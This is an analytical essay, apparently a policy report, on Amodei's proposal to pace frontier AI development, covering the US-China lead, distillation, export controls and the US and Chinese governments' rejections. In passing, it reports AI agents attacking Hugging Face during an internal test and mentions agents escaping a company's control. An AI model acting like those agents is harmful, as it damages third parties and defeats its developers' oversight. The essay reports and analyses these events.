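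Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two". A seven-month lead can't provide that while China continues at full speed. If the American companies worked at half speed, they would need 24 months to gain one extra year and 48 months to gain two. For the lead to last 24 months, Chinese progress would have to fall to about 79% of its old rate, and for it to last 48 months, to about 65%. His proposal therefore depends on something slowing China down, whether that is an agreement, the export controls or the American slowdown itself.

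The model assumes constant speeds, which is doubtful if AI is accelerating AI research. In that case, a month of lead represents more capability than it used to. thezvi wrote that "the months are denser now". A Chinese lab that reached the same stage could also speed up suddenly, and c would rise above 1.

The value of p is also in some doubt. Parrack (2026) points out in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. If steadier work avoided such setbacks, pacing might slow progress less than it appears to, and Parrack thinks it might not slow it at all. Halving a company's computing power also does not halve its progress, because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing power that the last one took.

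### Chinese progress that depends on American progress

If Chinese labs learn from American models, they will have less to learn from when American labs slow down. ChinaTalk calls this way of learning "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. It includes distillation, copying published techniques, and buying training data months later at a much lower price.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that distillation cuts the American lead by about 6.5 months. According to ChinaTalk, the institute reasons that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. Subtracting the 6.5 months leaves a gap close to the one Epoch measures. The evidence for the 6.5-month estimate is scarce, and much of it comes from experiments that DeepSeek published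 with its R1 model.

The model can include this dependence. Suppose half of Chinese progress depends on American progress. Halving American speed then cuts Chinese speed from 1 to 0.75 without any new restrictions, and a seven-month lead lasts 28 months instead of 14. Nobody has measured how much of Chinese progress depends on American progress, and the institute's estimate can't be used instead because it describes a share of the lead, not of the speed.

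There is better evidence that Chinese labs distilled American models on a large scale than there is for how much it helped them. ChinaTalk cites a campaign, attributed to Alibaba, of 151 million exchanges with American models, focused on software engineering. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. It added that American firms were helping to supply the data used to train Chinese models. But thezvi thought distillation was clearly part of the story of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and "nothing close to the whole story". Semafor noted that some experts doubted the White House's claim that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable.

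American companies have begun to block distillation by hiding their models' full reasoning and flagging suspicious accounts. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though the company expects attackers to find ways around them. Researchers have shown that a model can reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. When a model writes code on a customer's computer, the customer can still see each action it takes.

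If the defences worked completely, the American lead might grow to 13 or 14 months, but Chinese labs would then depend less on American progress and would slow less when it slowed. Supporters of pacing should therefore not assume both a longer lead and an equally large Chinese slowdown. In the illustration, a 13.5-month lead lasts 27 months if Chinese progress continues at full speed, almost the same as the 28 months that a seven-month lead lasts if half of Chinese progress depends on American progress.

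ChinaTalk also considers a rule under which labs would keep developing models but hold each one back longer for safety tests. If they waited an extra six months, Chinese labs would get new models to copy about six months later, so the true gap might hardly change. This would protect the lead better than slowing research would, but it would not pace development itself.

### Whether export controls could widen the lead

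The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, almost four years before Amodei proposed using these controls to widen the lead over the next three to five years. The record so far does not show much widening. Ahmed gives Epoch's current estimate of the lead as six to seven months, no larger than its average since 2023. CAISI found that the gap was growing, Artificial Analysis found that it was steady, and the UK institute found that it was shrinking in hacking.

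The controls may still have achieved a great deal, since without them China might have caught up. In congressional testimony in April, Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, attributed Chinese labs' lack of computing power to the controls and to the weaker performance and limited supply of Chinese chips, but also to a lack of capital. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Some of the difference in computing power would therefore exist without the controls.

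With American companies at full speed, a seven-month lead would double in three years if Chinese progress ran at about 81% of the American rate, or in five years if it ran at 88%. That seems possible if the controls tighten. But Amodei also wanted the companies to slow down. If American progress ran at half speed, Chinese progress would have to fall to half its old rate just to keep the lead from shrinking. To double the lead, it would have to fall to about 31% of its old rate for three years, or 38% for five. Nothing the controls have achieved so far suggests they could slow China that much.

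In mid-September NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* described how Chinese companies also got around the controls by remotely renting America's best chips in South-East Asian data centres. The Trump administration had been open to selling China the H200, a capable Nvidia chip, though Beijing had avoided buying it to develop its own industry. Washington had also held back from harsher action against smuggling, to which China could respond by restricting the rare earths that American manufacturers need for missiles and drones.

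Chan warned that the controls also encourage what they are meant to prevent. Chinese labs have worked hard to get more out of each chip, and China is trying to produce nearly every part of the semiconductor supply chain itself. Ahmed reports that DeepSeek has been moving to Huawei's chips, but Huawei is still far from filling the gap. According to The Decoder, the analysis that Anthropic cited in May put Huawei's total computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and projected a fall to 2% in 2027. If that is right, the difference in computing power will grow for at least another year. The forecast does not reach 2029, when Amodei's three to five years begin to run out, and building a domestic chip industry takes about that long.

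The best evidence for Amodei came after his essay, in late November, when Ahmed wrote that the gap could reach nine months. Ahmed cited, among other things, a delay at the Chinese developer Zhipu, the campaign against distillation and a move to close the loophole for renting chips. In the illustration, the two extra months would allow four more months at half speed, but the lead would still be well below the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hoped for by 2028.

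### Leads in computing power and in use

Parrack thinks the debate should concentrate on the American lead in computing power rather than the lead in research. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, a lower ratio than the Institute for Progress found between the top labs. He argues that this advantage will take years to erode, while a few months' lead in research could vanish overnight if China stole a model. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which he thinks might let it do research 1.9 times as fast from the same starting point. A company that had used up its lead could then regain it, so losing the lead would be less final than the simple model implies. The argument depends on the controls continuing to hold, and it would be weaker if China pooled its computing power and American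 companies could not.

Computing power matters for using AI as well as for developing it. Parrack calculates that the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China, even if the two countries' models were equally good. But a country with more chips won't necessarily use AI more widely. Bauschard points out that one country could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while the other has AI in more factories, hospitals and government offices. China already installs more industrial robots than the United States, and the House committee found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy. A slowdown limited to research would leave American companies free to compete in putting AI to use, and might even give customers time to make better use of the models they have.

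The calculations above let the lead fall to zero, which no American government would plan to do. Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none had a clear answer. She argues that they kept finding new reasons to think China was about to catch up, such as its electricity supply, data or engineers, although none of these could make up for its shortage of chips during a slowdown. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, put the lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts". If Washington had insisted on keeping four months of a seven-month lead, American companies could have run at half speed for only six months, and safety researchers would have gained three months.

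## Why Washington said no

On 10 September, before Amodei's essay appeared, Trump rejected the fear that AI could cause human extinction, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Over the following days, he and his allies gave four reasons for refusing to slow down: China would take the lead, the feared events would not happen, the government already had enough power, and the companies had hidden motives.

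### The first responses

When reporters questioned Trump at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, on Sunday 13 September, he said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins", as WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes him. He accepted that "we can put guardrails" on the technology, but complained that "negative forces", whom he did not name, were raising the subject. He was milder on the flight home, telling reporters that he wouldn't downplay concerns about AI and expected "more good than bad" from it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026).

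By Monday Trump was angrier. He wrote on Truth Social, his social media platform, that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. He accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel" (quoted in Raj, 2026, *I'm telling you, it's a hoax*). In another post he attributed the backlash to America's success and wrote "Don't kill the Golden Goose!", Business Today reports.

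Later that day Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone. *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Trump told the audience, "The whole thing is a hoax." He added that "we have to be a little bit careful", but that this didn't mean stopping an industry. Huang was less dismissive. He praised Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, for his courage, and said companies should take whistleblowers seriously. But he called predictions of the end of the world "not grounded in science".

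Vice President JD Vance, who also spoke on Monday, said the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to "regulate smartly" while staying ahead of China. He felt "a little bit weird" about companies begging the government to regulate them, which seemed to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse". He did not explain what he thought the companies hoped to gain, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation*.

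Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee on Tuesday that the labs were asking for an exemption from liability, and he urged Congress not to give them one, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. He also warned against regulatory capture, which he said would stop innovation.

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, had told CNN on Sunday that there should be no moratorium because "China will overlap us". He said America would lose the race if Congress rushed to regulate in an emergency session. On ABC the same day, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called for "decisive action now so that we can slow down". Members of both parties had demanded information from OpenAI and opened investigations. But the House began its recess on 17 September and was not due back until after the elections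 of 3 November. The Straits Times pointed out that even a Democratic victory would not ensure a law, because Congress needs two thirds of each chamber to override a veto.

### What the officials refused

Johnson rejected a moratorium and Trump refused to stop an industry, but Amodei had asked for neither. Their objections also applied to a slowdown, because both men were worried about losing ground to China. Trump made his position clear on 29 September, when he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

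Officials differed more about new laws. Trump thought they were unnecessary, and Johnson opposed passing them hastily. Vance hoped Congress and the White House would agree on rules so that the rules would last, but he didn't propose any. Bessent testified about what a law should not contain. None of them supported a legal limit on the pace of development.

Nobody in the administration objected to companies slowing down on their own. Johnson wanted the companies to lead in making AI safer. David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead". Huang, who holds no office, also called pausing and pacing "voluntary things they could do". Washington therefore left companies free to take the first step of Amodei's plan, letting in embedded evaluators. For the second step, it refused the law or antitrust waiver he wanted, which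 would have let them slow down together.

### Whether slowing down would hand China the lead

Amodei shared the fear that China would take the lead, so his plan let American companies slow down by no more than their existing lead. That fear is therefore a strong argument against an open-ended halt, but a much weaker one against a limited slowdown.

Trump also said that the United States was "leading by a lot". A large lead would make a short slowdown less dangerous, because the country would have more time to spare, but he drew the opposite conclusion. On 29 September, a few days after Washington and Beijing had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, he said that he hadn't wanted to do anything with China "because we're leading". On that view, no lead would justify slowing down, because a small one is too valuable to risk and a large one makes cooperation pointless.

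A more careful version of the argument is that estimates of the American lead disagree, a lost lead may be hard to recover, and a law would still bind American companies after a Chinese lab had suddenly caught up. Congress could reduce the last risk by adding a clause that suspends the limits when the gap becomes too small. Someone would then have to measure the gap reliably, including unreleased models from companies in both countries.

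Trump's slogan, "Whoever wins AI, wins", also assumes that the winner controls what it has built. If a swarm of agents escaped from an American company, the company's lead over its Chinese rivals would matter little. The slogan addresses the danger of Chinese domination but leaves out the loss of control, the danger Amodei most wanted time to prevent.

Trump suggested to Huang's audience that China might be behind the campaign for a slowdown. He gave no evidence, and the suggestion is hard to reconcile with Amodei's essay, which asked Washington for tighter export controls against China and which Beijing also rejected.

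### Whether the fears were a hoax

The companies' own disclosures showed that the summer's incidents were real, but Trump denied that something far worse would follow. In a post quoted by IBTimes Australia's *Trump Crashes Jensen Huang's Stage Talk*, he called the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity a hoax.

Huang's objection is fairer than Trump's, because Amodei did not base his forecast about the internet on any calculation. Raj mentions an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and no experiment can establish such a figure. But weak evidence for when an event will happen does not show that it won't. Trump did not base his assurance that it won't on any calculation either, and he did not discuss how the agents had behaved.

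Huang also said that the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks*. Amodei's whole case was that the choice had become real because safety research could no longer keep up with development at full speed, and Huang did not answer it. Nvidia had a great deal to lose from a slowdown. Its shares fell 3.4% that day, as investors worried that companies would spend less on AI. This doesn't refute Huang, but anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of Anthropic's interests should discount Huang's reassurances just as much because of Nvidia's.

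Other members of the administration treated the risks as real. Bessent told the House committee that the Treasury had been "working on safety nonstop" since Anthropic released Mythos. Banks had warned that advanced models could expose the Federal Reserve's payment systems to attack, according to *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026). One of those systems, Fedwire, carried more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, averaging over $5 million per transfer. In April Bessent discussed the danger with the Federal Reserve chair and the heads of the largest banks.

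Trump may have believed in the threat of cyberattacks and dismissed only the idea of an AI takeover. Bessent worried about more than criminals misusing a model. On 20 September he spent 12 hours in talks with China's vice-premier, He Lifeng. Afterwards he included uncontrolled agents among the major risks on which the two countries should agree, Reporter.gr's *Μπέσεντ* reports. That position was closer to Amodei's than to the one in the president's posts.

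### The powers Washington already had

Trump wrote that "we already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies" and that his administration had stopped Amodei, among others, from doing bad or potentially bad things. The June action against Anthropic gives this claim some support.

That month Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models before release. It called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to them up to 30 days in advance, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Bessent had helped shape the order, which also gave the Treasury a clearinghouse for software flaws. The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, coordinates finding and confirming flaws and distributing fixes.

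The government soon went beyond voluntary cooperation. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The administration feared that users could get around the models' safeguards against hacking. The Straits Times explains that the administration had to use export law because the United States has no law specifically on AI safety. Anthropic negotiated with officials and restored the models on 1 July. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit the release of a new model, according to a report in The Information that Mueller cites.

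The speed of the government's action supports Trump's argument. The executive branch took two leading models off the market without waiting for Congress, and Anthropic complied. No new statute could have worked as fast. The episode also shows that the administration would accept a 19-day delay in selling America's best models when it saw a security danger, although Anthropic could continue its research in the meantime.

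Powers over releases do not address dangers that arise before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on an unreleased OpenAI model during an internal test, so a pre-release review would have come too late. Criminal law would also have been of little use. Prosecutors usually act after the harm, computer-crime offences generally require intent, and OpenAI's staff had not intended an attack.

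Officials finished the testing framework by the deadline of 1 August. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details when the White House called them to a briefing. The White House would not comment on whether it planned to publish the framework. Companies outside the briefing therefore had little basis for deciding whether to volunteer for the tests. Secrecy may make the tests harder for companies to game, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tests cover loss of control or only hacking and other misuse.

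The powers existed, but their use depended on one administration's judgement of each case. A president who considers a danger a hoax has little reason to use them. Amodei wanted rules that would apply to every frontier company regardless of the president's view.

### Sacks's post and the replies to it

Sacks gave the most detailed version of the charge about hidden motives. He had made it before, in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Albergotti judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Trump had a different suspicion, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. The two men's accusations do not fit together well, because rules that would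 ruin Anthropic would be unlikely to entrench it.

Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces Sacks's post of 13 September, in which he first claims that Anthropic and OpenAI need nobody's permission to slow down if what they see in the lab is frightening. He wrote that the two companies are the frontier, with a duopoly on the most capable models and a lead that they themselves describe as widening.

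Sacks is right that no law stops a company from slowing down on its own. *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express reports that after its two-week pause in the summer, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run until it had new guardrails. On 28 September, OpenAI said it had delayed a release because of its researchers' concerns. These decisions count against the complaint, in the headline of TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*, that nobody seemed willing to slow down. They also support Sacks's point, since OpenAI made them without a waiver or a new law.

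The difficulty is how little one company can achieve. Suppose the leading company would reach a dangerous capability at time t₁ and its nearest rival at t₂. If the leader waits for d months and the rival carries on, the capability first appears at whichever comes earlier, t₁ + d or t₂. The delay is therefore

min(d, t₂ − t₁).

If a company with a two-month lead paused for a year, its rivals would catch up after two months, so the pause would delay frontier AI by only that long. Meanwhile, the company would lose customers, and perhaps staff, to a rival that might be less careful. Slowing down alone would still lower the risk of an accident at that company and leave rivals less to copy. But a long delay requires the nearest competitors to slow down too.

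If Sacks is right about the duopoly, the two companies could slow development considerably by acting together, until the next developer caught up. Google and SpaceXAI also build frontier models, so a lasting slowdown would probably need them as well. Sacks even seemed to recommend an agreement, telling the two companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". In the same post he told them to stop pretending that they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". Antitrust lawyers worry about this kind of agreement between dominant firms to hold back their products, and a presidential adviser's encouragement would not give the companies a legal defence.

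Specialists quoted in Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* disagree about how serious the antitrust problem is. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, thought the companies had trapped themselves by talking about slowing down. Competition economists ask whether an agreement reduces output before they ask what it was for. The companies could have offered to write safety protocols together, with slower releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, considered agreements that prevent a catastrophe good for competition. He argued that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects them, because it permits limits on competition that a legitimate joint project needs.

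The article also cites a European case in which carmakers worked together on cleaner engines and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. The case shows that a joint technical project can hide a harmful agreement. Unlike the carmakers, AI companies would be agreeing to do more for the public's safety, but they would also be agreeing to improve their products more slowly.

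The four subscribers who sued the companies on 18 September accept that safety may require a pause. They object that Amodei's form of cooperation is a shortcut that replaces each company's own responsibility with collective limits, according to Finance.ua's *Користувачі ChatGPT, Claude, Grok та Gemini подали позов проти розробників ШІ*. This is close to Sacks's view. Sacks is right to fear an unsupervised exemption, because companies could use safety talks to divide a market. Amodei had suggested that the government mediate the talks, which would reduce that risk. A law that applied to every company would make a private agreement unnecessary, but Sacks also opposed a regulatory approval process if it replaced product liability.

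He preferred to rely on liability itself. He wrote that the companies would face enormous claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that customers avoid models that behave unpredictably. He therefore considered slowing down "good business", whatever the companies said about altruism. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, similarly argued that customers will not buy a dangerous product.

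Liability gives companies a reason to be careful and lets them choose how. But Hugging Face was not a customer in the test that led to the attack on it. Its losses were small, so even a successful lawsuit would have cost OpenAI little, although the incident was a warning of something much larger. A company also cannot pay out more than it is worth. Clubic reports valuations of a trillion dollars or more for Anthropic and OpenAI, so either might survive a claim for the hundreds of billions in damage that Amodei feared from a botnet. If the harm were ten trillion, a company worth one trillion could pay only a tenth of it, and after a lasting loss of control there might be no working court to hear the case.

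Bessent called liability the best guarantee of safety, but he confused the waiver Amodei had requested with a waiver of liability. Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for conversations about safety, which would not stop an injured business from suing. Bessent's suspicion that AI companies wanted to avoid liability had more basis for OpenAI, which had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harms caused by AI. Liability is also compatible with limits on pace, since the law can require a company to test a product and still make it pay for the damage the product does.

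Sacks's last specific complaint was that METR, the evaluator Amodei had named, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, and became independent in 2023. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and its staff include former Anthropic employees, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026). Several of its main funders have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on AI risk research.

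METR refuses money from AI companies and says it cannot take donations from employees of the frontier ones, but it uses large amounts of free access to their models. Infobae reports that METR raised $71 million in the six months to August, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic's money, though it does depend on the companies' willingness to give it access. *ModelTalk*, a ChinaTalk podcast discussion, refers to METR's "monopoly on trust", which suggests there were few alternatives.

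The contract Anthropic announced on 15 October addresses part of the complaint. It gave six METR employees the access Amodei had promised and let them publish without the company's approval, apart from limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. This protects METR's right to criticise Anthropic but does nothing about its staff's friendships and shared assumptions. Anthropic later hired the consulting firm Accenture as another evaluator, for $1 billion over five years, The American Conservative reports. Accenture has fewer ties to the AI safety world, but Anthropic pays it. An evaluator chosen and paid by the government would avoid both problems, but creating one with the power to enter every frontier company would probably require the kind of law that Trump considered unnecessary.

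## Why Beijing said no

Chinese officials and state newspapers objected mainly to the measures against China in Amodei's plan, and said much less about whether AI should develop more slowly. Within three days of the essay's publication, they had accused him of spreading fear, serving Anthropic's commercial interests, and asking for China's help while trying to hold the country back. Beijing was already in a dispute with Washington over distillation, and at least one news report wrongly presented part of that dispute as a response to Amodei.

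### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September, four days before the essay appeared, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese developers of copying American models. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have sent American models millions of requests since at least late 2024 and trained their own models on the answers.

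The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique but objected to how these companies obtained the answers. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access from China, and the agencies wrote that the developers got around such limits through resellers known as "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions among teams, and spread their requests over many routes so that no single provider would notice. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), DeepSeek prompted models to write out their reasoning step by step, which teaches a method as well as an answer. MiniMax switched its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Moonshot allegedly drew on 18 American models.

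China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations were groundless and had no legal basis, according to the state news agency's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (Xinhua, 2026). But the ministry devoted much of its statement to defending distillation as a common and neutral practice, and did not discuss what any of the six companies had done. On the same day, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning attributed China's progress in AI to "self-reliance", according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. The two replies are hard to reconcile, since a company that learns from American models is not relying only on itself.

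The agencies named the models copied, the periods and the methods, so Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* went too far in complaining that they had provided no evidence. But they did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders have to take much of the account on trust. Their case against the Chinese government is weaker than their case against the companies. They wrote that the copying happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld points out that they gave no direct evidence of state direction.

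The commerce ministry also accused Washington of double standards, because American companies had disclosed in their own research reports that they distilled Chinese models. China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) had made the same charge in August. But Chinese developers release open-weight models for others to use and build on, as the ministry itself pointed out, whereas the agencies were complaining about customers who broke the seller's terms and hid who they were. The charge is stronger when applied to training data. CyberScoop notes that authors, artists and media organisations are suing American AI companies for allegedly training on their work illegally. If a company did use that work without permission, its objection to distillation is weaker.

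In Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, the ministry also complained that certain American AI companies were abusing dominant market positions by putting overly broad geographic restrictions and other unfair terms into their user agreements. It said Washington had made the allegations to justify those terms. The Trivium China Podcast, produced by a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, calls this a new argument and summarises it more broadly, as a claim that banning distillation is an unfair trading practice.

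The complaint has some merit, because a rule against using a model's answers to train a competitor protects the seller from competition. But the ministry did not name a company or a particular term, and it did not explain how a company that keeps Chinese customers out could dominate a market in China. If the real complaint is about being kept out, the remedy would be to open American models to Chinese customers, which would make distillation easier.

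The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies, and in the same statement offered to discuss AI risks in a dialogue the two presidents had already agreed to hold. It also objected that security agencies had issued the advisory, which in its view tied the interests of private companies to national security. Three days later, the head of one of those companies asked Washington to crack down on distillation in the name of safety. Chinese officials must have seen this as another attempt to tie private interests to national security.

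### The replies to the essay

The *Global Times* editorial came first, on Sunday 13 September. It called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose true aim was to curb China's development and exclude it from the global governance of AI, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). As an editorial, it has more weight than a reporter's article.

The editorial also described the essay as "packed with containment provisions", as quoted in KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The article's reporters counted 12 mentions of China in about 3,800 words, or roughly one every 300 words, so "packed" is an exaggeration. But those passages contained some of Amodei's most specific requests to the American government. The third step of his plan was to try to reach agreement with China, so the claim that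 he wanted to shut it out of AI governance is wrong. By warning that excluding China would raise the "risks of loss of control" worldwide, the editorial accepted, at least for the sake of argument, the danger that worried Amodei most.

The foreign ministry's reply on Monday has the most authority. Asked about the essay, Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and served no one's interest, and he called on all parties to promote open and inclusive development (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, *Global Times*). On Tuesday the ministry added that individual countries or companies could hardly produce an effective solution by themselves and that governance needed true multilateralism, according to *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争* in the Singapore newspaper *Lianhe Zaobao*.

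The ministry did not say in any of these quoted remarks whether AI should develop more slowly. Kendra Schaefer, Trivium's head of technology policy research, nevertheless described its response as a rejection of a coordinated slowdown. That is a fair description of the effect, since Beijing did not take up Amodei's offer. David Sacks went further, saying on Fox News that China had "already rejected" slowing down and using this as a reason for America not to slow down either, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Guo's wording left more room for negotiation than Sacks suggested.

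The commerce ministry probably did not respond to the essay. Stan reported on 14 September that the ministry had called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The same words appear in the ministry's statement of 9 September, where they refer to the advisory from three American government agencies. Stan seems to have mistakenly applied that quotation to the essay, which undermines the article's further claim that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post like White House policy.

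In an essay on AI risk published on 13 September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder others.

### The *China Daily* editorial

*China Daily*, a state-owned English-language newspaper for foreign readers, printed its editorial on 14 September. The phrase most often associated with the editorial outside China, a "self-serving bid for profit", comes from the Trivium China Podcast. Schaefer and the podcast's written introduction both attribute it to the newspaper. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*, a Bloomberg report, quotes only the word "self-serving". Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* has the longest extracts, which do not include the phrase but end with a warning against AI being "instrumentalized for personal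 profit". Trivium may have combined these two quotations, so it is safest to treat the full phrase as Trivium's description of the editorial, not as a quotation from it.

Profit was only part of the complaint. *China Daily* described the essay and Altman and Musk's support for it as a "coordinated play" to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies at home, and keep investors enthusiastic about American AI.

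The newspaper was right about the first aim, which Amodei had stated openly. He had written that his measures, if well executed, "would slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead". He was equally open about wanting new policies at home, although Trump did not respond favourably. OpenAI confirmed the next day that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, which partly supports the newspaper's claim about coordination. But the newspaper had named Musk's SpaceXAI as the third company instead of Google DeepMind, and SpaceXAI's part in the affair was a short public reply.

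*China Daily* also argued that America was turning to software restrictions because its chip restrictions had failed, and cited the success of DeepSeek and Kimi K3. This weakens its protest, because if the chip restrictions had failed, China would lose little when Washington tightened them.

The complaint about exclusion was better founded. The newspaper compared the companies' plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list, and added that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global". Amodei did want companies in democracies to agree on standards first, and governments to approach China in parallel or afterwards. Chinese developers would then face standards they had no part in writing.

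The editorial ended by saying that the two countries "should cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone", and by pointing to the planned safety dialogue as an opportunity. The newspaper was arguing about who should take part in discussions of AI safety, although the phrase about profit, read alone, would suggest that it was dismissing the subject.

### Whether Anthropic stood to profit

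Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, told the *Global Times* that AI companies profit in the short term from making their technology seem powerful, mysterious and dangerous. Once people believe that AI will decide national security, he argued, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation and makes it harder for competitors to enter the industry. In the same report, People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed to the pressure that cheap Chinese open models put on Anthropic.

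Anthropic did have a great deal of money at stake. It had made a profit in two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf, an American critic with no reason to defend Beijing, noted that it was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion, roughly a quarter of the world's annual output. Karpf thought Amodei's concern was genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions: "He is not worried enough to delay going public." Karpf also thought that every part of the plan benefited Anthropic, and that the company could revise any part that got in its way.

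Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) said that the companies were calling for a slowdown while speeding up their work on computing power, new models, share sales and rule-making. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst whom Qi interviewed, predicted that no company would really slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running".

Some of the companies' conduct contradicts Ma. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic had suspended training in the summer, and OpenAI delayed a release later in September. These measures were short or partial, but they slowed the companies down in a market where a rival can take the lead within months. Embedded evaluators are also meant to address Ma's suspicion, since they could report a company that didn't slow down when the others did.

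Anthropic's promise to let evaluators in before other companies did is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems. It carries some risk for a company about to sell shares, since the evaluators might publish something alarming. But it doesn't oblige Anthropic to slow its development, and Amodei had not named a pace that his own company would keep to.

Commercial self-interest explains some parts of the plan much better than others. Restrictions on Chinese developers would relieve Anthropic of low-priced competition and cost it almost nothing. A slowdown is harder to explain this way, because investors who buy shares in an AI company are mostly paying for future growth. Nvidia's shares fell as calls for a slowdown spread, which one would not expect if the plan were a scheme to keep investors interested. Amodei already wanted the chip restrictions in January, when he still thought a substantial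 slowdown was untenable. In September he added the call for a slowdown, which would cost Anthropic money unless a common limit also protected its leading position.

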